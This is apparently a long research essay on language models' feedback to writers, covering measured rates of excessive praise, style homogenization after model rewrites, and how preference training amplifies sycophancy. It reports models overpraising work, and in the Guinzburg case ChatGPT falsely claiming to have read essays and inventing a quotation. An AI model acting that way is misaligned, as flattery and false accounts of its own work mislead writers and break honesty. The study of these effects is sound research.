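The deserved praise, *W*, depends on how much better the contribution is than one would expect from that user:

*W* = 3.22 × σ(−1.34 + 4.23 × (*V* − *E*))

Here *V* is the quality of the contribution, which is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a score between 0 and 1 for moral reasoning. *E* is the expected score for such a user, which GPT-5.4 estimated. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so deserved praise rises with performance but levels off. For an arithmetic problem, GPT-5.4 estimated *E* at about 0.05 for a five-year-old and 0.97 for an engineer. If both answer correctly, the child deserves about 3.0 units of praise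 and the engineer about 0.7.

The last step subtracts deserved praise from observed praise. A negative difference counts as zero, so the method does not measure insufficient praise. The researchers did this separately for praise of the person, the process and the result, then combined the three scores in a weighted sum.

The constants in the formula come from human judgments. Two of the researchers labelled the praise in 1,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as appropriate or excessive. They fitted the formula to some of these labels and tested it on the rest, where it reached an AUROC of 0.92. GPT-5.4 reached 0.70 when asked to grade the replies. The amount of praise alone, with no information about the user or the contribution, reached 0.85. Context helped, but the amount of praise was often enough to identify the excess.

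### Why rates are higher where answers cannot be checked

The researchers applied the formula to four models in use in the first half of 2026. It flagged excessive praise in 12 percent of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15 percent from GPT-5.4, 29 percent from Qwen3 30B and 32 percent from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

These averages conceal a very large difference between subjects. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the formula flagged 41.9 percent of replies about moral reasoning but only 1.3 percent of replies to economics questions and 0.3 percent of replies to chemistry questions. On moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 reached 53.9 percent and DeepSeek V4 Flash 67.7 percent. The human labels, which cover a smaller sample and only two models, show the same pattern:

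| Subject | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Economics questions | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Chemistry questions | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| School arithmetic | 2.8% | 17.0% |
| Supposedly profound statements | 26.2% | 25.0% |
| Moral reasoning | 49.6% | 29.6% |

The gap between moral reasoning and chemistry is smaller in the human labels than in the formula's results. Annotators found excessive praise in 29.6 percent of Claude's replies on moral reasoning, with a margin of error of nine points, compared with 41.9 percent by the formula. In chemistry, they found more than the formula did. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but by either measure the rate is several times higher for moral reasoning than for chemistry or economics.

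One likely reason is that a known answer limits what a model can plausibly say. If a user picks the wrong option in an economics question, the model can work out that "excellent answer" is false, but it has no such check on the claim that a piece of moral reasoning is nuanced. The content of the praise fits this explanation. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted the praise by subject and found that praise for insight, such as calling a remark original or sophisticated, was both the most common kind and the most often excessive. Praise for getting a task done was excessive far less often.

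Some of the gap may come from the experiment's design. The score adds up praise across sentences, so a long discussion of a moral question can score higher than a short reply about an arithmetic problem. In the template for the profound statements, the user also called the statement profound, which resembles the "I really like the poem" condition in the earlier experiment. A model might praise the same nonsense less if the user presented it neutrally. But the human annotators judged each reply as a whole and found the same gap, so summing the praise cannot fully explain it.

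The researchers also sorted the exchanges into ten groups by how much praise they deserved. For GPT-5.4, average deserved praise, adding together the three kinds, rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, but the praise it actually gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. A poor contribution and an excellent one therefore received fairly similar praise. This doesn't show that GPT-5.4 was unfair to the best contributions, because the researchers fitted the formula to detect excess and it is unreliable as a measure of shortfall. But a writer learns little from hearing that a chapter is strong if a weak chapter would have earned nearly the same words.

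When the researchers added "What do you think?" to the user's message, the rate of excessive praise rose in all four models. It rose from 10.0 to 13.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.4 to 37.7 percent for Qwen3. Writers who want feedback can hardly avoid asking a question like this.

### How close this comes to fiction

The study included no novels, stories or poems. The closest it came was the profundity task, in which a user presents a sentence they wrote and hopes for admiration. Some of the replies resembled the praise given in writing workshops. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" as having "a poetic, contemplative quality" and called the tension between "jumble" and "balance" interesting. A model that responds this way could presumably also overpraise a weak paragraph about grief.

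The resemblance is otherwise limited. The task uses single sentences with almost no content, so the researchers could be confident that the sentences deserved little praise. A draft novel usually has both merits and faults, and a model could overpraise it by describing the merits at length and leaving out the faults, which a test with one-sentence nonsense does not measure.

The moral-reasoning task is closer in this respect, because the user submits a longer piece that can be good in some ways and poor in others. Its scoring guide also gave the researchers a value for *V*. Fiction has no agreed scoring guide. To run the same study on novels, researchers would need several independent readings of each manuscript, and the readers might not agree. Even with very short stories, Rashkin and colleagues' raters hardly agreed on whether a story was perfect.

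Together, the results make it likely that models overpraise fiction more often than answers to economics questions, because judgments of fiction are at least as hard to check as judgments of moral reasoning. The results are not enough to estimate a percentage.

### Essays that ChatGPT had not read

In *Diabolus Ex Machina* (June 2025), the writer Amanda Guinzburg published what she presents as unedited screenshots of a conversation in which ChatGPT praised her work without having read it. She had asked for help choosing essays to link in a query letter, the short pitch a writer sends to a literary agent. Her post appeared about a month after OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering.

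*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) goes through Guinzburg's conversation with ChatGPT in detail. When Guinzburg asked how ChatGPT would know which essays were strongest, it replied that it would read them "the same way an editor or agent would". She sent a link to the first essay, and ChatGPT called it "a stunning piece" and praised its "unflinching emotional clarity", although it had not retrieved the text.

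Guinzburg later grew suspicious because ChatGPT's comments on one essay had left out Madonna and Instagram, and she asked whether it was really reading the essays. ChatGPT answered that it had read every word and quoted a phrase she had not written, which described Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown". After more questions, ChatGPT said that it had not been able to open that essay, but implied that it had read the ones on Medium, a publishing site. According to Stone and Stojnić, that was also untrue.

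The praise had no connection with the merits of the essays, though they may be good enough to deserve it. Its wording hints at this, because a critic could attribute clarity, intimacy and restraint to almost any personal essay. Such praise is as generic as stock advice. Asking for a quotation is an obvious precaution, but it worked here only because Guinzburg knew her own essays well enough to recognize an invented one. ChatGPT has also invented quotations from other people's work. In The New York Times' *I Teach Creative Writing. This Is What A.I. Is Doing to Students* (2025), a writing teacher describes the "affirmation" in her conversations with AI. When she asked ChatGPT how Montaigne had defined the essay, it gave her one useful quotation and invented two others.

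Guinzburg gave the model links, and a writer who pastes in the whole text avoids that failure. The case is also a single conversation that attracted attention because it went so badly, so it is not evidence of how often a model praises text it has not read.

### Who decides what counts as flattery

In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the main ways of measuring sycophancy, from questions such as "Are you sure?" to scoring by a second language model. They object that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the behaviour as sycophantic. Language models used as judges have biases of their own, and a test that gives the user a persona may count reasonable personalization as flattery. Where evidence from people is lacking, they recommend a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias".

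The objection applies to the experiment with liked and disliked poems, which used GPT-4 to judge the comments and did not ask poets whether they felt flattered. The word "sycophancy" also suggests a wish to gain favour, which the experiment could not detect. But some of its evidence does not depend on anyone's perception. Claude 2's claim about sunlight was false and appeared only when the user disliked the paragraph. This is sycophancy regardless of how the user felt, because Claude 2 sacrificed accuracy to agree with them.

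Vennemeyer and colleagues partly answer the objection. Besides their own labels, they collected judgments from two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years of teaching experience, who received a definition of praise but no training in the researchers' standards. The teachers agreed moderately with each other, at 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and less with the researchers, at an average of 0.45. The formula still predicted the teachers' judgments with an AUROC of 0.84, so outsiders can recognize excessive praise, though they differ somewhat on how much praise is excessive.

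However, the teachers were bystanders reading invented exchanges in which nobody had anything at stake. For creative work, it would probably be a mistake to ask the people who receive the praise instead. An author who believes that her novel is brilliant will find it reasonable for a model to agree, so she would be least likely to report the flattery that worked best on her. Her reaction could show whether the praise pleased her, but readers who do not know what the model said are best placed to judge whether the manuscript deserved it.

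### The case for encouraging beginners

A person writing a first story may need encouragement more than an accurate ranking of its faults. Praise can increase motivation and persistence, according to research that Vennemeyer and colleagues cite. A beginner who gives up after a harsh critique loses the chance to improve, and a model that is too kind may do little harm.

The same research also links excessive praise to self-esteem that depends on success and to less resilience after failure. Writers who submit work to agents and journals are often rejected. Praise seems to help when the recipient thinks it is sincere and deserved. Much of this research concerns children and students, and Vennemeyer and colleagues did not measure how models' praise affects people. They accept that a teaching tool for children might reasonably give much more encouragement than a tool for professionals.

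Their formula already makes an allowance for beginners, but this can mislead them when the work is fiction. Suppose readers could agree that a story was worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the formula, it would deserve about 1.6 units of praise if it came from a beginner expected to score 0.2, and about 0.2 units if it came from an experienced novelist expected to score 0.8. That is sensible for two pupils in a class, but a literary agent would make no allowance for the beginner. The beginner could easily take praise for progress as a sign that the story was ready to send out.

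Critics can avoid much of the conflict between kindness and accuracy by saying what standard they are using. "For a first story, the quarrel is very well done" can be true even if "The quarrel is very well done" is not. A critic can also praise the care that went into a revision without overrating the result. A critic could tell the beginner who wrote the butcher's story that Ruth's talk of meat prices is a real achievement for a new writer, and also that an agent would probably stop reading at the buyer's letter.

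## What happens to the prose when the suggestions are followed

Even if a writer discounts a model's praise, following its suggestions can move her work away from how she normally writes, which she may notice. It can also help make different writers' work more alike, an effect she cannot detect from her own work alone.

Writers losing their own style and their writing becoming more alike are separate effects, and either can occur without the other. If three writers revised their stories to imitate Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf and Raymond Chandler, all three would lose their own style, but their stories might differ more from one another than before.

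### Better drafts, less variety

A common way to measure homogenization is to look for a rise in mean pairwise similarity. A program turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that similar texts get similar lists. Comparing two lists gives a similarity score, which is 1 when they match and usually much lower when the texts have little in common. For *n* texts, the mean over all the pairs is

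*M* = (sum of the similarity scores of all pairs) ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Suppose three students write stories about siblings, and the three pairs of drafts have similarities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, so the mean, *M*, is 0.45. Each student then asks a model for help. The first draft gets livelier dialogue, the second loses a dull middle section, and the third gets an ending that readers can follow. But the model also gives all three a last scene in which the siblings admit their feelings and forgive each other. The similarities are now 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and *M* is 0.65.

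If readers gave the three drafts 4, 5 and 6 out of ten before the changes and 6, 6 and 7 afterwards, every student would be right to think the help had worked. Someone reading all three would still find less variety. Quality and similarity can rise together because each draft's mark is independent of the other drafts, while *M* depends only on comparisons between them.

In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser found that access to a model's ideas raised the quality of individual short stories but made the stories more similar to one another. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He studied argumentative essays. Some participants wrote alone, some with the pretrained model GPT-3, and some with InstructGPT, its preference-trained version. InstructGPT made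 the essays more alike, while GPT-3 had no statistically significant effect. The two models contributed to the essays to a similar extent, so preference training may be the cause.

### The same feedback, carried out by students and by models

When a model revises an essay, it is usually impossible to know what the author would have done with the same advice. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by using 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars in a piece that could run in a local newspaper. A human expert commented on everything from the claims and evidence to word choice, and the student then revised the essay.

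The researchers gave the first drafts and the expert's comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. In separate prompts, they asked the models to make a general revision, make minimal edits, correct only the grammar, complete the essay or expand it. This let them compare the models' revisions of each essay with the student's own.

The models changed the essays far more than the students did. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each word occurs in two texts and is 0 when the proportions are identical. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku distorted the essays least of the three models, but still averaged 0.48 when given a general request. GPT-5 mini reached nearly three times the students' level. The models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and used 57 to 90 percent more adjectives, while the students seldom changed the frequency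 of any part of speech by more than 5 percent. Requests to complete or expand an essay naturally produce large changes, so the fairest comparison is with the request for minimal edits, where the models still cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent.

Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, removed "perhaps" and changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion, so the essay now opposed self-driving cars for a reason that favored them. In another essay, a student compared the cars to something out of *Back to the Future*, and Gemini's expanded version replaced the film reference with "futuristic fiction".

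Abdulhai and colleagues also plotted the embedding of each essay before and after revision. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further, in much the same direction, and into a region where no student's essay had been. This is good evidence that the models impose a shared style, but weaker evidence that the essays became more alike. If every essay moved the same distance in the same direction, the distances between them would not change, and a similarity score might or might not rise, depending on how the researcher calculated it. Convergence in the stricter sense requires the essays to move closer together, and Abdulhai and colleagues' evidence for that is mostly how the plots look.

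The students and the models in this experiment worked from the same comments, so the additional change must come from who did the revising, not from the advice. The models' emotional language increased less when they revised with the comments than without them. But a human expert wrote the comments, so the experiment shows what happens when an author or a model follows human advice, not what happens when an author follows a model's advice.

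The measures also record how much an essay changed, not whether it improved. Some of the students may have done too little.

### What changes in a personal story

*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) uses texts that are closer to fiction than opinion pieces are. They are 300 first-person accounts of real experiences, averaging 244 words, from sources such as Reddit posts and oral-history interviews. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three different instructions: improve it while preserving its meaning, simply rewrite it, and improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone".

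Van Nuenen tracked 13 features that researchers use to describe style. When asked to improve the stories, all three models changed each feature in the same direction. The table gives the average change for nine of them.

| Feature | Average change |
|---|---|
| Dashes | +326% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% |
| Emotion words | +14% |
| Word length | +8.5% |
| Sentence length | +7% |
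| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Contractions | −31% |

The figure for dashes looks dramatic partly because the original stories had so few, but the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 percent. The models changed the stories about as much when the instruction left out the word "improve" and only asked them to rewrite.

In the rewritten stories, the narrators also used fewer clauses about doing or perceiving something and fewer words such as "because". They used more phrases such as "looking back" and more abstract nouns such as "realization". These shifts were moderate, but they amounted to less showing and more telling. A model could therefore advise a writer to "show, don't tell" and then do the opposite when asked to apply that advice. Something like this happened when ChatGPT applied its own advice to "The Ninch".

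#### Asking the model to preserve the voice

Van Nuenen measured each change in standard deviations so that different features could be compared. The instruction to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by about a third, from 1.11 to 0.76, but most features still moved in the same direction as before.

The instruction limited the models' additions more than their removals. It reduced the increases in emotion words and word length by about 55 percent, but the losses of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10 to 15 percent. Two features were exceptions, as contractions stayed roughly level on average and the drop in clauses about doing and perceiving almost disappeared.

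The instruction to preserve the author's voice sometimes seems to have encouraged embellishment. One narrator had comforted a stranger online and described feeling "nothing but the purest form of happiness". Claude, given this instruction, added the sentence "Something inside me shifted" and made her "genuinely, quietly happy". The new version is more literary but doesn't sound like her. A writer who uses this instruction still has to compare the result with the original line by line.

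#### Whether the stories became more alike

Van Nuenen also measured how much the stories differed from one another, which plots of movement cannot show. Claude's rewriting reduced the variation between stories on 78 percent of 58 style features, Gemini's on 74 percent and GPT-5.4's on 60 percent. This is homogenization of style in the strict sense. For example, contractions became rarer in transcripts of speech but slightly more common in written recollections that were already formal, so both kinds of story moved toward the middle.

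Another test used a program to match each rewritten story to its original by style alone. The program correctly matched 14.3 percent of GPT-5.4's versions, 1.7 percent of Claude's and 1.0 percent of Gemini's, compared with 0.3 percent expected from guessing. The study included no human editors for comparison. They would also have corrected spelling and broken up run-on sentences, so some of the lost variation may be due to ordinary copyediting. It is also unclear which of these changes readers would notice.

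The results also show that a rich vocabulary within each story doesn't prove variety across stories. After rewriting, each story used a wider range of words, but the stories became more alike.

Claims that rewriting preserves meaning call for similar caution. Van Nuenen used embeddings to compare originals with rewrites and found an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), where models polished human drafts, 87 percent of the scores were above 0.95. Such scores make it unlikely that a model changed the topic. But reversing a reason, as in the essay on self-driving cars, changes only a few words, so the similarity score could easily stay high.

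A story of 244 words usually has one voice, but a novel may have many. If rewriting moves both informal and formal prose toward a middle register, it could make a novel's characters sound alike. Ruth's clipped remarks about the price of beef might gain a few clauses and Joan's longer speeches might lose their hesitations, so that their quarrel in the cold room would become a conversation between two equally articulate women. The study did not test this, but a novelist could check for it by reading each character's lines separately.

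### Editing a draft that a model wrote

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether editing a model's draft is enough to restore a writer's personal style. The 81 participants chose kinds of writing in which they cared about sounding like themselves, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. They wrote some pieces alone. For the others, they listed the details they wanted to include, received a draft of about 150 words from an OpenAI model, and edited it until they were satisfied.

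Participants' edits brought the drafts closer to their own unassisted writing and further from the model's, according to a measure built to recognize authors by their style. Some participants replaced "assistance" with "help", and one cut a flowery tribute down to "an amazing man". But the edited texts were still much closer in style to the model's drafts than to the participants' unassisted writing. They also resembled other participants' edited texts more than they resembled their own authors' unassisted writing. As a group, the edited texts were more varied than the model's drafts but less varied than the unassisted texts.

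The participants did not seem to notice. They rated the edited texts as representing their style just as well as the ones they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future.

Baumler and colleagues may have underestimated how well the editing worked, because each participant edited one kind of piece and wrote a different kind alone. An apology and a set of vows by the same person will differ in style anyway. This matters less for the finding that the edited texts were more alike than the unassisted ones, because both sets of comparisons were between different people. The participants may also have been right about their own style, if the measure picked up features they do not care about.

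The model wrote first here and the person corrected it, so this is still not editorial feedback. But feedback often leads to the same arrangement. A critique that ends with "for example, you could write" gives the author a model's sentence to adapt, and an author who adapts many such sentences is doing what these participants did.

### Signs of convergence in published writing

If these effects were as strong in ordinary use as in experiments, published writing should be growing more uniform. The evidence for this is mixed and comes from scientific papers.

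*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looked for traces of an author's native language in the English of research abstracts. The traces are weaker in abstracts from after language models became available than in earlier ones. Having a model rewrite the abstracts weakened the traces further, by more than the difference between the two periods. The paper treats this second result as an upper bound, because one model rewrote every abstract in full, whereas real authors use different tools, use them selectively or do not use them at all.

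Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, examined 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at a leading conference on human–computer interaction. They conclude that the prose has not become homogenized, partly because vocabulary grew more varied. Varied vocabulary alone proves little, as van Nuenen's stories show. Their better evidence is a count of four-word phrases shared between papers, which began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and was back at its historical level by 2026.

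A count of repeated phrases would not detect growing similarities in tone or structure, and scientific papers follow strict conventions, so they have less individual style to lose. Even so, the count is a reason not to assume that the effects found in experiments with complete rewrites will be as strong in published writing.

### From rewriting to advice

Most of this evidence concerns prose that a model wrote or rewrote. When a model only gives feedback, the writer still writes the prose, which should weaken both effects. If the writer of the butcher's story agrees that Ruth should say plainly that she feels betrayed, the writer still has to find Ruth's words, and might choose some that no model would have. The model's dashes, missing contractions and abstract nouns don't pass directly into the story.

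The content of the advice does have a homogenizing effect, since many authors can carry out the same suggestion in their own words. The stories in Doshi and Hauser's study became more alike when the model contributed ideas. Advice may therefore damage an author's sentences less than rewriting does, while still affecting the plots and themes that structural feedback addresses.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. About half of the 55 had the model write much of the essay. These heavy users reported that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were as satisfied as the people who wrote without a model. The proportion of their essays that took no side was 69 percent higher than in the group without a model.

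The other 28 used the model for information or advice, or hardly at all. Their essays were spread out on the plot much like those of people who had no model. That is encouraging, but the participants chose how to use the model, and those who relied on it less may have been more confident writers with firmer opinions. The group also included people who refused to have the model write anything, so it is a poor test of the effect of advice.

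#### Sounding boards and ghostwriters

In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) asked experts and nonexperts to write advertisements with a model acting either as a "ghostwriter" that produced most of the text or as a "sounding board" that gave feedback on the person's own text. They judged quality by the number of clicks each advertisement received on social media. Feedback improved the nonexperts' advertisements. Ghostwriting brought no significant benefit and made the experts' work worse, apparently because people stayed too close to the model's version.

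Feedback also brought the nonexperts' advertisements close in meaning to the experts'. This is an improvement for an advertiser, but it could be a warning for a novelist, since it means that advice alone was enough to move people's texts toward an existing standard. It does not quite show homogenization, because each nonexpert's advertisement could have moved toward a different expert's, and the advertisements might then have remained as varied as before.

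#### Suggestions and questions

The closest comparison with a direct measure of variety is *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025). Its 486 participants proposed new uses for parts of a car, such as its cameras or speakers. Some got no help and some could chat freely with GPT-4.1. Others first wrote down an idea of their own, and GPT-4.1 then responded in one of these ways:

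- It rewrote the idea, and the participant could edit the result.
- It offered alternatives and suggestions, and the participant did the rewriting.
- It offered analogies from other fields and then asked questions, and the participant developed the idea by answering them.

To measure variety, the researchers calculated how far each idea lay from the average of the starting ideas in its group, then repeated the calculation after the participant had finished. This distance fell by 0.09 when the model rewrote the idea and by 0.03 when it made suggestions. It rose by 0.07 when the model asked questions.

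Suggestions therefore narrowed the ideas about a third as much as rewriting did. Rewriting and questions both led to significantly better ideas than no help, but suggestions did not. The likely reason is that most people who received suggestions contributed little themselves. In a sample of the conversations, a quarter of them added nothing of their own, and more than half added only small details that the model had already proposed. Everyone in the sample who answered questions developed their idea substantially.

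The difference between suggestions and rewriting is less certain than it appears from these numbers. The finished ideas written after suggestions were not significantly more varied than the rewritten ones. The gain from questions also needs careful interpretation, because ideas can all move away from their starting point in the same direction. The finished ideas in the questions group were more varied than the rewritten ones, but no more varied than those of people who chatted freely. Maier and colleagues reached the same overall conclusions in a second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students. Both experiments used ideas a few sentences long at most, so they provide no evidence about prose style.

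#### Advice that applies to anything

Much of the feedback from models is stock advice, and *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) tested similar advice. In one of its two experiments, people had two minutes to think of creative uses for an everyday object, such as a tire or a bottle. Some saw seven uses generated by GPT-4o, some saw seven general strategies for finding uses, and some saw nothing. After three objects and a minute of playing the video game Snake, everyone tried a new object without help.

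Kumar and colleagues report that seeing the strategies made people's ideas more alike, even after the help stopped. The strategies, taken from a standard brainstorming checklist, contained no answers to copy and would suit almost any object, much as "show, don't tell" would suit almost any story. If craft advice works in the same way, it could influence work that a writer never shows to a model. Human workshops presumably do this too, as Nguyen complained, but a few widely used models reach far more writers than any workshop.

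#### The missing experiment

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most of the earlier studies it reviews compare text written only by models with text written only by people. Revision after feedback falls between the two. A short search found no experiment that measured whether stories become more alike when writers revise their own work after receiving only comments from a model.

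Such an experiment would not be hard to design for short stories. Researchers would collect first drafts, give some authors comments from a model, others comments from a human editor and the rest no comments, and have all of them revise alone. They would then compare the rise in *M* across the three groups, once for style and once for plot. Without the human-editor group, a rise in the model group would not show that models are worse than human editors, whose advice may also make stories more alike. For novels the experiment would take much longer, since a revision can take months. It would also need a measure that works across hundreds of pages, because two novels could share a plot and an ending even if almost none of their sentences were alike.

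## How preference training can reward flattery and vagueness

A model that overpraises stories or gives stock advice could have acquired the habit in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. Preference training can then make the habit rarer or more common, depending on the scores that flattering and honest critiques receive. Even a slight preference for the habit among raters can make it much more common.

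### From comparisons to scores

Raters might have to choose between two critiques of the butcher's story. One calls the ending superb, and the other points out that the buyer's letter reveals the sale too early.

To turn these choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. For two critiques, A and B, of the same story:

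P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t))

Here *x* is the request, including the story, *r* is the score the reward model gives a critique, and σ is the logistic function used in the formula for deserved praise. The probability that raters choose A is 50 percent if the two scores are equal, 62 percent if A leads by 0.5, and 88 percent if it leads by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would leave the probabilities the same.

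The scores do not record the raters' reasons. If 62 percent of raters prefer the flattering critique, its score is about 0.5 higher than the other's, whether they found it more accurate, enjoyed it more or read the story too quickly to see that the letter mattered.

### From scores to a changed model

Next, the developer adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring critiques. An unrestrained model might drift toward strange text that happens to score well, so the developer usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when training balances the two perfectly. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of preference training that uses a reward model.) The result is a known formula:

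π⋆(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(βr(x, y))

In this formula, π_base(y|x) is the probability that the starting model writes critique *y* in response to request *x*, and π⋆(y|x) is the probability after training. Training multiplies the probability of each critique by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The tilt strength β is higher when the developer lets the model move further from the starting model to increase reward. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", since the results must be rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

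Suppose that 30 percent of the starting model's critiques flatter the author, that each of these scores 0.5 more than any honest critique, and that β is 2. Relative to the honest critiques, the flattering ones gain a factor of exp(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72:

new share = (0.30 × 2.72) ÷ (0.30 × 2.72 + 0.70) ≈ 0.54

With β at 2, the share of flattering critiques rises from 30 to 54 percent. With β at 4, it would reach 76 percent. The result also depends on the starting share. If only 5 percent of the critiques had been flattering, the share would rise to about 13 percent with β at 2, and a model that never flattered would not start flattering.

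### When a trait becomes more common

Real critiques do not fall into two groups with fixed scores. The first theorem in Shapira and colleagues' paper covers the general case. Let *g* be any measurable trait of a critique that stays within fixed limits, such as the proportion of sentences that contain praise. It could also be 1 if the critique recommends "show, don't tell" and 0 if it does not. Then:

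average of *g* after training − average of *g* before = Cov(*g*, exp(βr)) ÷ Z

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the starting model's critiques with more of the trait tend to have higher values of exp(βr), and negative if they tend to have lower ones. Z, the average of exp(βr) over all the starting model's critiques, is always positive, so the trait becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive. In the example above, if honest critiques score 0, the covariance is 0.36 and Z is 1.52, which gives the increase of 24 percentage points.

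Because the formula is exponential, training can make flattery more common even when flattering critiques score lower on average than honest ones, so average scores alone can mislead a developer. Suppose again that 30 percent of critiques are flattering and that honest ones score 0. Of the flattering critiques, 80 percent are mild, and raters prefer them to honest criticism 60 percent of the time, so they score 0.4. The other 20 percent are absurd, like the comparison with Alice Munro, and raters choose them only 5 percent of the time, so they score about −3. The average flattering critique then scores −0.28. With β at 0.2, the share of flattering critiques falls slightly. With β at 2, it rises to 43 percent, because training almost eliminates the absurd flattery while the mild kind becomes more common.

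The formula assumes that training finds the exact best balance between reward and penalty, and Shapira and colleagues' analysis of raters also assumes unlimited comparisons. Real training only approximates these conditions, and a reward model can make errors that no rater made.

### How often agreement scores higher

Shapira and colleagues mainly studied agreement with a user's false belief and mention excessive praise as a separate kind of sycophancy. Their theorem applies to both, but only measurement can show whether flattering critiques score higher than honest ones.

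The researchers compared how reward models score replies that agree with a user's false belief and replies that correct it. They took factual questions and added a mistaken opinion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge a correct answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the corrections a higher average score on most prompts, but favoured the agreeing replies on roughly 30 to 40 percent.

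To test whether these scores predicted behaviour, the researchers then used best-of-*N* sampling, in which a model writes *N* replies and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Raising *N* made the chosen reply more likely to agree with the user's mistake on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less likely to on the others. A preference-trained model also agreed with mistaken users more often than a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

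Researchers could easily run a similar test on fiction, with 64 flattering and 64 honest critiques of each story. The hard part would be deciding which praise was undeserved.

#### When authors are the raters

Raters could favour agreement because they share the user's mistaken belief, or because agreement seems more supportive even when they do not share it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. They did not test this. If they are right, a hired rater who compares critiques of a stranger's story should reward flattery less than the story's author would. But hiring independent raters would not remove the problem, since they might still prefer the kinder critique.

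#### What raters rewarded in practice

Sharma and colleagues tested how assistants respond to poems a user likes or dislikes. They also examined human choices between pairs of replies, which Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or less assertive. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices when the others were equal. It correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

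Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply raters chose. Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, but preference training can magnify a small advantage. If raters chose flattering critiques 56 percent of the time, those critiques would have an advantage of 0.24 in log-odds, and training with β at 2 would raise their share of the model's critiques from 30 to 41 percent.

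Sharma and colleagues wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the reward model that had helped train Claude 2. A persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better and usually outscored the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. The tests were demanding because the researchers had picked each endorsement as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

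An honest critique could lose in the same way, because a rater may prefer fluent praise to a bare correction such as "The ending does not work." A critique that explains how the letter spoils the ending has a better chance, but only if the rater has read carefully enough to follow the explanation.

Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude 2 adjusted its feedback more to the user's opinion of a text as preference training went on. But it already did this at the start of that training, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed. When they instead used the reward model for best-of-*N* sampling, two other kinds of sycophancy decreased: accepting a user's wrong answer and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Preference training is therefore probably one cause of flattering feedback, but its effect varies with the behaviour and the method.

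### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If preference training makes agreement with false beliefs more common because agreement scores too highly, the developer can lower those scores. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change that stops the increase. For requests that contain a false belief, the corrected score is

r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y)

where *A* is 1 if the reply agrees with the belief and 0 if it does not. The penalty λ is

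λ = (1 ÷ β) · log(m₁ ÷ m₀)

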